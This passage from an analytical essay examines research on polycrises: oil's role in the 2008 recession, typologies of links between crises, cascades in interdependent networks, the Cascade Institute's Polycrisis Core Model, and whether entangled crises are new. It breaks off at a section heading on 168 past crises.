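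Molloy and Shan (2010), in *The Effect of Gasoline Prices on Household Location*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They compared neighbourhoods with long and short commutes within the same metropolitan area, using house prices from 202 areas between 1981 and 2008. A 10% rise in the price of petrol reduced building in the long-commute places by 10% after four years, relative to places closer to jobs. It made no significant difference to house prices. Their explanation is that builders put up fewer new houses, so existing ones kept their value. They also found that unusually large changes in petrol prices did not have a different effect, which counts against a special threshold at $4.

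The suburban story could still be partly right. Molloy and Shan did find hints of an effect on house prices where builders could not easily add or cut back housing. They studied prices and construction, not defaults, and a family with a large mortgage and no savings might default over an extra hundred dollars a month even if the average house held its value. But the average American household spent $2,715 on petrol in 2008, about 5% of its budget. A rise in that bill would threaten the world's banks only if many families were already very close to default.

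### How much did oil contribute to the recession?

Hamilton makes a good case that oil damaged the economy by other routes, and he gives particular weight to car sales. From May to July 2008, sales of American-made light trucks, including sport utility vehicles, were more than 25% lower than a year earlier, while sales of American-made cars fell by only 7% and sales of imported cars rose by 10%. A general loss of income would have reduced sales of all three, so the pattern suggests that buyers were avoiding vehicles that used a lot of petrol. The American car industry lost tens of thousands of jobs as a result.

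Hamilton also offers some unintended support for the long fuse. The price of oil rose 59% between July 2004 and August 2005, from $41 to $65, and American consumers barely reacted. When it rose 86% between August 2007 and June 2008, from $72 to $134, they cut back sharply. He argues this was because households could afford the first rise but not the second.

To estimate the overall effect, he used two existing statistical models to calculate what growth would have been without the oil shock. The model by Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí gives oil a modest role in recent decades, while his own, from 2003, gives it a large one. He also did a simpler calculation that leaves out only the fall in car output.

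| US economic growth, percent a year | Late 2007 to third quarter of 2008 | Late 2007 to end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Without the fall in car output | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Without the oil shock, Blanchard and Galí's model | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Without the oil shock, Hamilton's 2003 model | +4.2 | +3.2 |

Hamilton himself finds the last row hard to believe, since it would mean the housing crash contributed almost nothing to the downturn. He thinks only that, without the oil shock, economists would have called the period up to September 2008 one of slow growth and not a recession. Blinder agreed, and suggested that the real recession began on the day Lehman failed. David Romer, another economist at the same meeting, thought that Hamilton had significantly overstated oil's role, partly because the 2003 model did not account for how much less energy the economy now needs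 for each dollar of output.

Later work mostly supports the smaller estimates. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, used 200 economic data series to estimate how far different shocks pushed American output below its trend. By the third quarter of 2008, the shortfall in their model was 4 percentage points. Oil shocks contributed between 1 and 1.4 points, depending on how they were measured, and financial shocks about 1.5. By mid-2009 the shortfall was 9.2 points. Financial shocks contributed about 6.2 points and oil shocks between 0.8 and 2.1. These contributions overlap, so they don't add up to the total, and Stock and Watson warn that their measures of the shocks are often weak. Still, oil seems to have mattered about as much as finance in the first few months and far less once the banks began to fail.

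In *The Role of Oil Price Shocks in Causing U.S. Recessions*, Kilian and Vigfusson (2014) show that estimates of how much oil prices reduced American output during the financial crisis depend heavily on the model. The estimated loss is 5% in a model that assumes, as some economists do, that oil hurts growth only when its price climbs above its recent highs. It is at most 1% in a simpler model, in which price rises and falls have equal and opposite effects. In the published version, Kilian and Vigfusson (2017) conclude that the simpler model fits the data better.

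Oil's small contribution to lost output does not settle whether it triggered the banking crisis. Hamilton suggests that falling incomes and house prices raised mortgage arrears to the point where people began to doubt the solvency of the whole financial system. If so, a modest stress from oil could have been decisive, just as a stress of 0.5 was for the region that already had 0.6, but so could any other modest stress that year. Hamilton says nobody knows whether avoiding the recession would have prevented the financial collapse or only postponed it.

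The effect of the banking crisis on oil is much clearer. It eased the energy crisis instead of amplifying it. Petrol prices were already falling in August, before Lehman failed, and the severe slump that followed ended the energy crisis by the winter. Homer-Dixon and colleagues report the fall in the oil price but still describe the two crises as combining synergistically, which is true of the summer of 2008 at best.

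### Does energy synchronise the other systems?

Oil appears in both of the paper's cases, and from this Homer-Dixon and colleagues hypothesise that the global energy system helps to synchronise other systems, such as finance and food, so that they reach breaking point together. Synchronisation happens when many similar parts send each other signals that reinforce what they are already doing, much as a clapping audience can fall into a single rhythm without a conductor. Energy is their main candidate because all the other systems use it. They say trade, transport and the internet might also synchronise crises, but those depend on energy too.

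They call the hypothesis provisional, and dependence on energy alone gives it little support, because every system also depends on fresh water and labor. An essential resource can make crises coincide only when its price or availability changes, so the hypothesis is really about energy shocks.

*Oil shocks and economic recessions* (Hamilton, 2011) provides the most striking evidence in its favour. Since the Second World War, an increase in oil prices preceded every American recession but one, and a recession followed every disruption of the oil market but one. This is a good record, but it covers only recessions in one country. It doesn't show that food crises, political crises or bank failures cluster around oil shocks. Central banks may also have caused part of the pattern. At the 2009 meeting, the economist George Perry argued that the US Federal Reserve had deliberately caused the recessions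 of 1980 and 1982 to bring down inflation.

Another objection is that expensive oil may have been a symptom of a global boom. Lutz Kilian, the other official commentator on Hamilton's 2009 paper, argued that a surprisingly strong world economy, especially in Asia, drove up the price of oil from 2003 onwards. Metal prices support this, because a global boom can explain their rise more easily than oilfields past their peak can. Between June 2001 and June 2008, inflation-adjusted prices rose by 332% for crude oil and 235% for metals.

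If Kilian is right, the boom was the common driver, and oil was one of the ways it did damage. He also suggested that low American interest rates and lax regulation may have fed the boom. Homer-Dixon and colleagues come close to saying this when they trace rising oil consumption to growth fuelled by easy credit. On that reading, credit is at least as strong a candidate as energy for what synchronised the crises of 2008. The choice between the two readings affects policy, because neither tighter lending rules nor new oilfields would do much about the problem the other is meant to fix.

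Two cases from one year are not enough to decide between them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues present the cases as illustrations of their framework and note that the two could count as a single episode involving three systems. A proper test would also include periods when the same stresses were high but no crisis followed. They suggest starting by listing every event of the past century that meets their definition of a crisis and checking whether the pattern has changed.

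The paper contains one possible comparison. Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after a drought, and by the spring of 2011 food prices were about 20% higher than in 2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think this probably helped trigger the uprisings that began in Tunisia and spread across the Middle East and North Africa. But the world's banks did not collapse again. High food prices spread trouble through one region's politics, which fits the idea of a cascade but not the idea that the big global systems tend to fail together.

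### The oil shortage that did not come

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expected energy to become scarcer and the adjustment to be rough. They wrote that output from mature conventional fields was falling 6% to 7% a year, and that fracking and similar techniques might partly make up for the loss. These techniques did far more than that. American crude oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, and world output set new records. From 2015 to 2020, oil mostly sold for less than half its 2008 peak.

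They measured scarcity by the energy it takes to produce an extra barrel, and fracked oil takes more energy than oil from an old conventional well, so higher output doesn't directly refute them. But in both of their 2008 cases, the high price of oil did the harm. If oil can become scarce in their sense while staying cheap for years, this kind of scarcity is a poor guide to when the next crisis will come.

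The other defence is that they predicted alternating gluts and shortages, and pointed to the glut of 2014 and early 2015, when supply exceeded demand by only 1% or 2% and the price halved. That is fair, but a forecast of both is hard to prove wrong. They did better with a more specific warning that oil markets had little slack and that a political conflict could set off a wider crisis, though they were thinking mainly of the Middle East. When energy, food and public finances next came under strain together, in 2022, the energy shock came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not from exhausted oilfields.

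## How do crises in different systems become entangled?

The 2015 paper on synchronous failure describes links between oil, banks and grain, but doesn't sort them into kinds. Michael Lawrence of the Cascade Institute, Homer-Dixon and four other researchers have since listed six kinds of link. Only two of the six involve one crisis making another worse. The best numerical work on such links comes from ecology and the mathematics of networks, but it doesn't measure how real social crises affect one another.

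### A ball in a basin

Lawrence and colleagues start with a crisis in one system, which they picture as a ball rolling in a basin. The ball's position represents the system's condition, such as how full the hospitals are or how fast prices are rising. Small disturbances nudge the ball, and the sides of the basin roll it back towards the middle. The sides represent the negative feedbacks that keep a system steady.

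A stress makes the basin shallower. A trigger pushes the ball, and a push that would hardly matter in a deep basin can send the ball over the rim of a shallow one. The system is in crisis while the ball is outside any basin and many people are suffering as a result. The crisis ends when the ball rolls back or settles into a different basin, just as a burnt forest may regrow or turn into grassland. If the ball returns to a basin that is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

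In the stress-trigger-crisis model, the stress and the trigger are usually different things, such as a drought and a lightning strike. But the trigger can be the last small increase in the stress itself. A crisis can also worsen the stress that helped cause it. For example, a financial crisis that began with too much debt may leave governments owing even more.

The idea of a basin covers what happens after the breakdown, which the 2015 ratio of stress to coping capacity does not. The new basin may be better than the old one, or it may be dreadful and hard to leave. Slavery and imperialism harmed people for centuries because they were stable, so Lawrence and colleagues do not count them as crises.

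The picture is less useful for working out what caused a crisis. Nobody can measure the depth of the basin that holds world finance, so an analyst can explain any crisis afterward by saying that the basin was shallow. The choice of trigger also depends on where in a chain of events the analyst starts. Lawrence and colleagues name the collapse of Lehman Brothers as the trigger of the 2008 crisis, while the 2015 paper suggested the price of petrol three months earlier.

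### What counts as a global polycrisis

Lawrence and colleagues count crises in several global systems as a global polycrisis only if interactions between the crises change the total harm and the crises significantly degrade humanity's prospects.

A polycrisis is harm that has already begun, whereas a systemic risk is only a possibility. Catastrophic and existential risks differ from a polycrisis mainly in scale. By the definitions Lawrence and colleagues use, a catastrophe kills 10% to 25% of humanity or brings down civilisation, and an existential catastrophe kills everyone. A polycrisis could become that bad, but it could also ruin livelihoods for decades while killing far fewer than 10% of people. An asteroid could wipe out humanity without a polycrisis, because it would be a single event.

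The threshold for "significantly" in the definition of polycrisis is deliberately vague, so two analysts could agree on all the facts of a bad year and still disagree about whether it was a polycrisis.

They also conclude that people must deal with entangled crises as a whole and cannot resolve them one by one. This doesn't follow from the definition. If one crisis worsens a second but the second doesn't affect the first, a government can end the first and then deal with the second, which will be milder. Their conclusion holds only when each crisis worsens the other and neither will end while the other continues.

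### Six kinds of link

The six kinds of link combine stresses, triggers and crises in different systems:

- Common stresses: an ageing population puts more demands on hospitals and also leaves the economy with fewer workers.
- Common triggers: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the sanctions that followed, set off crises in both energy and food.
- Interacting stresses: hungry families spend their money on food instead of schooling or tools, which keeps them poor, and poverty keeps them hungry.
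- A stress that causes a trigger elsewhere: a warming climate disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, so a virus is more likely to jump between species and start a pandemic.
- A crisis that worsens stresses or causes triggers elsewhere: Covid-19 deepened inequality, and governments' emergency spending triggered inflation.
- Crises that act on each other: a war diverts money and attention from climate change, while climate disasters push people to migrate and fight over resources.

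In their guide, Lawrence and colleagues reduce these six links to four, partly by combining common and interacting stresses. But the division between the first four of the six and the last two is more important.

The first four kinds of link can operate without any crisis affecting another. If a country with an ageing population kept its hospitals out of crisis, its economy would still be short of workers. The invasion would have disrupted Ukraine's grain exports even if it had not disrupted energy. These four help explain why crises arrive together, but only the last two kinds pass the test of amplification, which is that preventing one crisis makes the other milder. The definition of a polycrisis requires harm from interactions between crises, so at least one of those two kinds must be present.

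The war example shows that the sixth kind can work without physical contact between the two systems. The war can make the climate crisis worse just by occupying the people who would otherwise be working on it, even if it releases no carbon. Those people are like the single fire crew that two burning valleys had to share.

Links between crises can run in one direction or form a loop. A pandemic, for instance, forms a loop when infections overwhelm hospitals, which then fail to contain the infection. Lawrence and colleagues think such loops do the most damage because each turn strengthens the next.

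### What passes from one system to another

A crisis in one system can affect another only if there is a route between them. Lawrence and colleagues name four carriers that can take harm from one place or system to another: energy, matter, information and biota (living things and viruses). A hurricane can involve all four. Its wind carries energy, its floodwater is matter, germs breed in the water, and news of the storm may cause a panic. The carriers travel along what the paper calls conduits, such as shipping lanes, pipelines, power lines and internet cables. An interrupted flow can also cause harm, as when a power cut leaves homes without heating in winter.

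The list encourages an analyst to name the channel through which a crisis spread from one system to another. However, it rules out very little, because "information" includes money, laws and ideologies as well as news, and almost any effect one group of people has on another involves at least one of those.

They use metronomes to explain how crises might come to coincide. Several metronomes with the same tempo start out of step on a board that can slide from side to side. Each swing pushes the board slightly, and the board passes the push on to the other metronomes. When two happen to fall into step, they push the board harder together, which draws in a third, and eventually all of them swing in unison. Nobody coordinates them, and a casual observer may not notice the board.

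The metronome analogy shows that a shared connection can synchronise things without a shared cause. But metronomes tick regularly and already have the same tempo. Banking crises and famines don't come at fixed intervals, so it's unclear what synchronising them would mean. The analogy also concerns only the timing of crises, not their severity. Lawrence and colleagues say that people sometimes call events "synchronised" simply because they happen in quick succession, which a common trigger can explain without a shared connection.

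### Links among thirty ecosystem changes

Ecologists have gone further in counting such links. In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, Rocha, Peterson and colleagues (2018) studied 30 types of regime shift, which are large, lasting changes in how an ecosystem works. For example, a rainforest can turn into savannah after deforestation and a change in climate.

They used a database in which researchers had reviewed more than 1,000 scientific papers and drawn a diagram of causes for each type of shift. They joined the diagrams in pairs and looked for three patterns:

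- In driver sharing, the same outside cause appears in both diagrams. Climate change, for instance, affects both coral reefs and the Arctic.
- In a domino effect, something in the feedback loops of one shift is a driver of the other. Nutrient pollution can remove the oxygen from coastal water, and the lack of oxygen can weaken nearby reefs.
- In a hidden feedback, joining the diagrams creates a loop that neither contains alone.

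They treated driver sharing as a control case because a common driver can make two shifts coincide without either affecting the other, whereas amplification requires one shift to affect the other.

The 30 types give 870 pairs, counting each direction separately. About 35% of the pairs had only shared drivers. About 45% had a domino effect or a hidden feedback, often along with shared drivers, and the researchers found no connection in about 19%. Among the domino effects, large, slow shifts such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet tended to affect faster, more local ones such as the loss of kelp forests, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

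The 45% looks high partly because the standard for counting a connection is low. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018) explains that a link in a diagram means at least one paper provides some evidence for it. A chain of several such links may be possible but too weak to matter, which is why Rocha and colleagues call the connections "plausible". They didn't estimate how often one shift sets off another, so the 45% is not the probability of a cascade.

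A connection such as a hidden feedback may also weaken both shifts instead of strengthening them. *Network resilience* (2020), a review that covers the study, notes that researchers don't expect all reported cascades to amplify each other. Researchers also use the term "cascade" in different ways. According to the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a key difference is whether one shift must cause the next.

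Lawrence and colleagues applied three of the study's ideas (shared drivers, dominoes and feedbacks) to global systems such as finance and food. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses. But nobody has an equivalent database for social crises, so there is no comparable figure for how many pairs of crises are plausibly linked.

### When two networks depend on each other

Rocha and colleagues counted links but could not determine their effects. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), later published in *Nature*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues instead assumed a simple set of links and calculated exactly what would follow.

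In one model, a network of computers controls a network of power stations. Each station needs one particular computer for its instructions, and that computer needs the station for its electricity. Within each network, the nodes (the stations or the computers) are connected at random. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network.

Now suppose an accident destroys some of the power stations. The computers that depended on them lose power. This cuts other computers off from the main cluster, so they fail too, and the power stations that depend on them shut down. That breaks up the power network further, which disables more computers. The failures keep spreading between the two networks until either the remaining nodes stay connected or none are left.

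Let *k* be the average number of links that a node has within its own network, *p* the fraction of nodes that survive the initial accident, and *S* the fraction still working at the end. For a single network with random links and no partner, the result is:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The term e^(−kS) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the main cluster. So the equation says that a node works if it survives the accident and has at least one link to the cluster. In the coupled pair, it needs such a link in both networks, so the chance enters twice. The solution that Buldyrev and colleagues derive is equivalent to:

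S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square makes the collapse sudden. When the cluster is small, the expression in brackets is roughly *kS*. In the single network, the right-hand side is then about *pkS*, which exceeds *S* as long as *pk* is above 1, so the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is about *pk*²*S*², which is much smaller than *S* when *S* is small. A small cluster therefore can't sustain itself, and the cluster must be either large or absent.

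The coupled pair collapses when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*, a threshold that Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, also give. With four links per node, the thresholds are 1/4 = 0.25 for the single network and 2.4554/4 = 0.614 for the pair. An accident would have to destroy 75% of the single network to break it up completely, but destroying about 39% of one network is enough to bring down both networks in the pair. Solving the two equations for four links per node shows how differently they fail:

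| Nodes that survive the accident | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

When 80% of the nodes survive the initial failure, coupling makes little difference. At 62%, more than a third of the pair still works, but losing another 2% of the nodes destroys all of it. Just above the threshold for collapse, about 31% of the nodes are still working, so an operator watching that number would see no sign that it was about to fall to zero.

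The model also reverses a standard result about hubs, the few nodes with very many links. Hubs protect a single network against random damage because they keep the other nodes connected. But when two networks are coupled, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Coupled networks with large hubs are therefore more fragile than those without, given the same average number of links.

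This is a clear case of amplification, because the same accident does far more harm when failures can pass back and forth. The assumptions make the case unusually severe. Every node has exactly one partner and cannot work without it. There are no repairs, substitutes or backups, and dependence never helps, so a strong network can't support a weak one.

The collapse can be gradual if some nodes can manage without a partner, as a computer can if it has an emergency generator. Havlin and colleagues find that the collapse is still abrupt when 80% of the nodes depend on a partner, but that when only 10% do, the network declines gradually, much as a single network does. Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, show that the collapse changes from sudden to gradual at a critical strength of coupling.

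The usual real-world example is the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003. Havlin and colleagues present a simulated cascade on a map of the Italian power grid and the communication network that controlled it. They assume that each communication server depended on the nearest power station, so the simulation shows how such a blackout could spread rather than how this one did. They also say that connections between banks, insurers and other firms played a major role in the financial crisis, but they don't test this.

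The model has better support from laboratory evidence. According to *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, physicists have built the model out of two superconducting layers. When a grain in one layer stops superconducting, it gives off heat, which makes grains in the other layer stop too, and the researchers observed the abrupt transition that the theory predicts. This confirms the mathematics for a material that behaves as the model assumes, but food and finance may not behave that way. A bank can survive the failure of a borrower, and a country that loses one supplier of wheat can often buy from another at a higher price.

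### Feedback patterns that recur

A different approach is to look for familiar feedback loops. *Polycrisis patterns* (Collste, Apetrei and colleagues, 2025) adapts three system archetypes to polycrises. System archetypes are simple arrangements of cause and effect that occur in many fields and tend to produce the same behaviour in each.

"Converging Constraints" begins with growth that runs into a limit, using the combustion engine as an example. Firms reinvest their profits in building more engines, which emit more carbon dioxide, and the warming climate eventually makes production harder. The polycrisis version adds limits in other systems, and these limits tighten one another. For example, heatwaves make people use more air conditioning, which strains the power supply and, if the electricity comes from fossil fuels, adds to the warming.

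In "Deepening Divides", an early advantage attracts more resources and grows. Rich countries can afford flood defences that poor ones can't, so each climate disaster widens the gap between them. The wider gap makes it harder for them to cooperate on climate change and other crises, such as food shortages.

"Crisis Deferral" describes a quick fix that makes the problem worse later. For example, doctors prescribe antibiotics, which cure infections but make resistant bacteria more common. Hospitals then face higher costs and patients they can't treat. Resistance may also harm farming, because farm animals need the same drugs.

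These diagrams help people notice a loop they might have missed, but they don't establish that the loop exists or is strong enough to matter. Collste and colleagues call their diagrams illustrative, leave empirical testing to others and say they are unsure whether some links are positive or negative.

Uncertainty about even one link is serious, because a single link can reverse a whole loop. If warming increases energy use, and energy use increases warming, the loop strengthens itself. But Collste and colleagues note that in cooler places warming reduces the need for heating. The first link is then negative, so the loop dampens itself. The diagram has the same shape in both cases, and only measurement can show which effect is larger worldwide.

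### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute has tried to move from diagrams to calculation with its Polycrisis Core Model, which the institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page describes as a tool for exploring plausible futures in 2040. The model relies on expert judgments because, according to Homer-Dixon, models built on equations need precise measurements, and so favour physical processes and neglect social ones. Expert knowledge about societies usually takes a looser form, such as medium confidence that one event would lead to another.

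*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), the latest version of the model, divides the world into 11 systems, including the economy, energy, food and the world order, and gives each three to five possible states. Health, for instance, can have a high, medium or low burden of disease. Choosing one state for each system produces one of 4,050,000 possible scenarios. The team then uses cross-impact balance analysis, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in the 2000s, to find the scenarios whose states support one another.

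In a made-up world with two systems, the economy can grow or slump, and countries can cooperate or fight. Experts score the effect of each state in the left-hand column on each state along the top, from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes). In each row, the scores for the states of one system must add up to zero, because anything that makes growth more likely must make a slump less likely.

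| | Economy grows | Economy slumps | Countries cooperate | Countries fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy grows | | | +2 | −2 |
| Economy slumps | | | −2 | +2 |
| Countries cooperate | +1 | −1 | | |
| Countries fight | −3 | +3 | | |

The scenario of growth and cooperation is consistent because each system reinforces the other's current state. Growth favours cooperation over fighting, by +2 to −2, and cooperation favours growth over a slump, by +1 to −1. A slump with fighting is also consistent, but the other two scenarios are inconsistent. If the economy grows while countries fight, for example, the fighting pushes the economy towards a slump and the growth pushes countries towards cooperation.

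The analyst then works out where each inconsistent scenario would end up. One rule is to change only the system under the greatest pressure, measured by the gap between its current state's score and the best score available. In the scenario with growth and fighting, the gap is 6 for the economy and 4 for relations between countries, so the economy changes and the scenario ends in a slump with fighting. A slump with cooperation ends in the same state. Its gaps are 2 for the economy and 4 for relations, so the countries start to fight.

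Both inconsistent scenarios lead to the bad outcome, but this result depends heavily on the experts' scores and on the rule for updating the systems. If the experts change cooperation's effect on growth from +1 to +3 and its effect on a slump from −1 to −3, a slump with cooperation leads to the good outcome instead. If both systems change at once, the scenario alternates forever between growth with fighting and a slump with cooperation.

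The full model has 1,832 such judgments and uses a version of the first rule that also forbids impossible jumps between states. Only 11 of its roughly four million scenarios are consistent. Homer-Dixon highlights three of them:

- "Illiberal blocs", with illiberal democracies, rival blocs and low growth, attracts about 1.67 million scenarios, or 41% of the total.
- "Mad Max", with very weak states, widespread violence and failing food production, attracts about 690,000, or 17%.
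- "Hope", with strong democracies, international rules and clean energy, attracts about 52,000, or just over 1%. Even here the world warms by between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

These shares give equal weight to every combination of states, including many that nobody expects, so they are not probabilities. The real world starts from one particular combination, and Homer-Dixon's team estimates that it is only four steps from a starting point that leads to Hope, which is closer than the 1% might suggest.

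The shares have also been unstable. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a blog post about a webinar Homer-Dixon gave in November 2024, reports about 500,000 scenarios for Mad Max and 100,000 for Hope. Within six months, Mad Max went from five times as large as Hope to thirteen times, although the model's numbers of systems, states and consistent scenarios stayed the same. According to the post, Homer-Dixon also called the model somewhat crude and said that the choice of rule affects the outcome.

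This makes some of his other statements too strong. In his summary of an earlier version, Homer-Dixon (2025) wrote that the model predicts the future states of the entire global system. The 2026 presentation says that the Hope scenario is "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it emerges mathematically from scientifically grounded judgments. The mathematics can show that a hopeful world is consistent with the team's beliefs about cause and effect, but not that those beliefs are right. The team plans to publish its matrix and reasoning, so critics will at least be able to change a judgment and see how the results change.

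It is also unclear what the scores measure. Homer-Dixon says they express confidence that one state promotes or inhibits another, but the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* page describes them as measuring how strongly it does so. If the scores express confidence, adding them up would let a tiny effect that an expert is certain about outweigh a huge one that the expert is unsure about.

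The model is better suited to studying where the world might settle than how crises spread on the way there. It has no triggers and no real passage of time. It also adds up the effects on each system one pair at a time, so the score for one influence is the same whatever else is happening. In a similar model of a mosquito-borne disease, the germ's influence on an outbreak would have the same score even in a country without mosquitoes.

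## Are interacting crises new, and do they amplify or dampen one another?

Crises have interacted for centuries, as critics of the word "polycrisis" point out. Its defenders cite figures showing that the world has become far more connected since 1980, but these don't show that crises now coincide more often. Crises also don't always make one another worse, and in several well-documented cases one has eased another.

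### Is it just history?

The historian Niall Ferguson made the best-known complaint about the idea of polycrisis at Davos in January 2023. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he listed a financial crisis, a populist backlash, a second cold war, a pandemic and a war in eastern Europe, and said that "this is history happening". The panel was discussing whether globalisation was in retreat, and he cited data on that subject, noting for instance that Russia's trade with Europe had risen in money terms during the war because Russian exports cost more. He then called deglobalisation mostly an illusion, "like the polycrisis", but gave no data about crises.

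Andreas Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist, develops the objection in The Business Standard's *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?* He accepts that today's crises, such as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation, are linked, but not that this is new. Scientists have long studied feedback loops and tipping points, and countless factors combined to bring down the Roman empire. He thinks the change is that people now realise how little they understand. He advises them to pick a crisis they know something about and get back to work on it.

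Historical examples support Kluth. Quartz lists the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), in which religious conflict, dynastic quarrels, failed harvests and plague overlapped in central Europe. The First World War is a clearer case of amplification. Troop movements helped spread the 1918 influenza, and censorship kept people from learning about it, so the pandemic would probably have been milder without the war. The war and the pandemic together then weakened the states that had to manage the peace.

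Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood of the Cascade Institute replied to Ferguson in a newspaper article, *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*. They concede that crises have converged before, as energy and economic shocks did in the 1970s, but argue that today's crises are more numerous and varied, and do far more harm together than they would separately. They also say that humanity has never before changed the planet so much. The Earth now absorbs about 0.9 watts per square metre more energy than it emits, which worsens storms, droughts and heatwaves. The researchers accuse historians like Ferguson of assuming that this generation will pull through because earlier ones did.

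Ferguson's own view of history gives little support to that assumption. In the World Economic Forum's *If this is a 'rupture' can the past help us see what comes next?* (2026), he says history has no cycles and reality is too chaotic to predict. If he is right, earlier recoveries are a poor reason to expect another.

Tooze (2023), in *On deglobalisation and polycrisis*, replies that "just history" begs the question, because anyone who calls a run of shocks normal needs some idea of which shocks to expect. He adds that the globalisation of the 1990s was supposed to bring a new era, so people who call the present turmoil ordinary are admitting that the promise failed. This is a fair point about disappointed hopes, but Tooze also needs a baseline to call the coincidence of shocks abnormal, and he doesn't give one.

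### "A polycrisis" and "the polycrisis"

Some of this argument arises because people use "polycrisis" in two senses. Lähde, in *The polycrisis*, separates "a" polycrisis, meaning any set of entangled crises, such as the food and financial crises of 2008, from "the" polycrisis, meaning the present period of world history. Ferguson is talking about the first when he says that this has all happened before, but the Cascade Institute's researchers are talking about the second when they answer with the planet's energy balance.

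Lähde, a Finnish philosopher, defends the word "polycrisis" against critics who call it vague. He says that nobody can keep a popular word to one meaning, and that "nature" and "sustainability" remain in use despite having several. He thinks it is reasonable to ask whether "a polycrisis" adds anything to the tools historians already have, and that only experience with the concept can answer this. But he insists that the present period is unique. There is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere than at any time in human history, and wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the world's mammals by weight.

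The period is unique in those respects, but we can infer little from this about how its crises interact. Lähde goes too far when he concludes that our ability to learn from history is negligible. A ban on grain exports, for example, raises prices abroad whatever the level of carbon dioxide. His distinction is more useful as a warning to researchers that they can compare polycrises to learn which links matter, but have nothing to compare the whole present era with.

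### How much more connected is the world?

The case for novelty depends heavily on connectivity. Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, gives these figures:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | 1980–2020 | Nearly tripled, to 1.8 billion a year |
| Air freight | 1980–2020 | Rose sixfold, to 180 billion tonne-kilometres a year |
| Internet users | 1980–2020 | Rose from almost none to 60% of the world's population |
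| Trade in goods, at current prices | 1980–2022 | Rose twelvefold, to nearly $25 trillion a year |
| Container traffic through ports | 2000–2020 | More than tripled, to almost 800 million standard containers a year |

The first row greatly understates the growth in air travel because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air fleet in 2020. Airlines had carried about 4.5 billion passengers the year before. The trade figure overstates growth because it includes inflation. American consumer prices rose about three and a half times over the same period, which suggests that real trade grew between three and four times.

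A crisis can also cut the connections that spread it, as the air travel figure shows. Governments restricted travel on purpose in 2020, and Homer-Dixon wants them to do so routinely when a new virus appears. International tourist arrivals also fell during the financial crisis, after growing from 25 million in 1950 to more than 900 million in 2007.

That second example comes from *Are We Entering an Era of Concatenated Global Crises?* by Biggs, Biggs and colleagues (2011). One of them, Reinette Biggs, later co-wrote the 2015 paper on synchronous failure. They define concatenated crises as ones that begin at nearly the same time, spread quickly and interact across the globe, and they give two reasons to expect more of them. Global causes such as climate change increasingly outweigh local ones, so distant places come under strain together. Greater connectivity also spreads local problems, including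 those people cause by accident while trying to help. For example, when Vietnam encouraged farmers to grow more coffee, some of them became better off, but the world price fell and Mexican growers suffered.

Both mechanisms are plausible, and the paper supports them with a detailed study of the 2007–08 food crisis. But one case can't show that a new era has begun, because it doesn't show how often such crises occurred in earlier decades. The paper also points out that connections help people respond to crises. The World Health Organization, for instance, automatically searches the web for early signs of epidemics.

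Disease offers the strongest evidence that connectivity has changed crises in an important way. Homer-Dixon notes that cholera took years to cross the world in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, while a new infection can now do it in weeks, which leaves less time to prepare. But medicine has also become faster. Quartz points out that researchers produced a vaccine during the Covid pandemic, which nobody could have done in 1918.

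### Do crises coincide more often?

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood say that global risks are "amplifying, accelerating and synchronizing". They give better evidence for the first two claims than for the third. They report that the planet warmed by about 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010 and that scientists expect 0.27°C per decade between 2010 and 2040. They also list nine outbreaks of animal-borne disease since 2002, including SARS, Zika and Covid.

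The list of outbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks. It omits outbreaks between the appearance of HIV and 2002, such as Ebola in Zaire in 1995 and Nipah virus in Malaysia in 1998. Few of the listed outbreaks were global crises by the Cascade Institute's own definition. The argument for synchronising is also a forecast that extreme weather and pandemics will strike together more often in the coming decades, because warming makes outbreaks more likely.

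Even if every kind of crisis did become more common, this wouldn't show that anything was synchronising them. Suppose there are *n* systems, and each has an independent chance *p* of being in crisis in a given year. The chance that at least two are in crisis together is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

If ten systems each have an independent 5% chance of a crisis in any given year, two or more will be in crisis in the same year about 9% of the time. Doubling each system's chance to 10% raises that to 26%, so coincidences become about three times as common even though no crisis affects any other. Counting twenty systems instead of ten, with the chance still at 5%, also gives 26%. Better reporting or a longer list of things to worry about can therefore make the world look more synchronised than it used to be.

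The 2015 paper proposed listing the crises of the past century. To show real synchronisation, a researcher would also need to estimate how many crises would coincide by chance, and find that the actual number exceeds that estimate by a growing margin. Neither the critics nor the defenders discussed here offer such a count.

### What 168 past crises show

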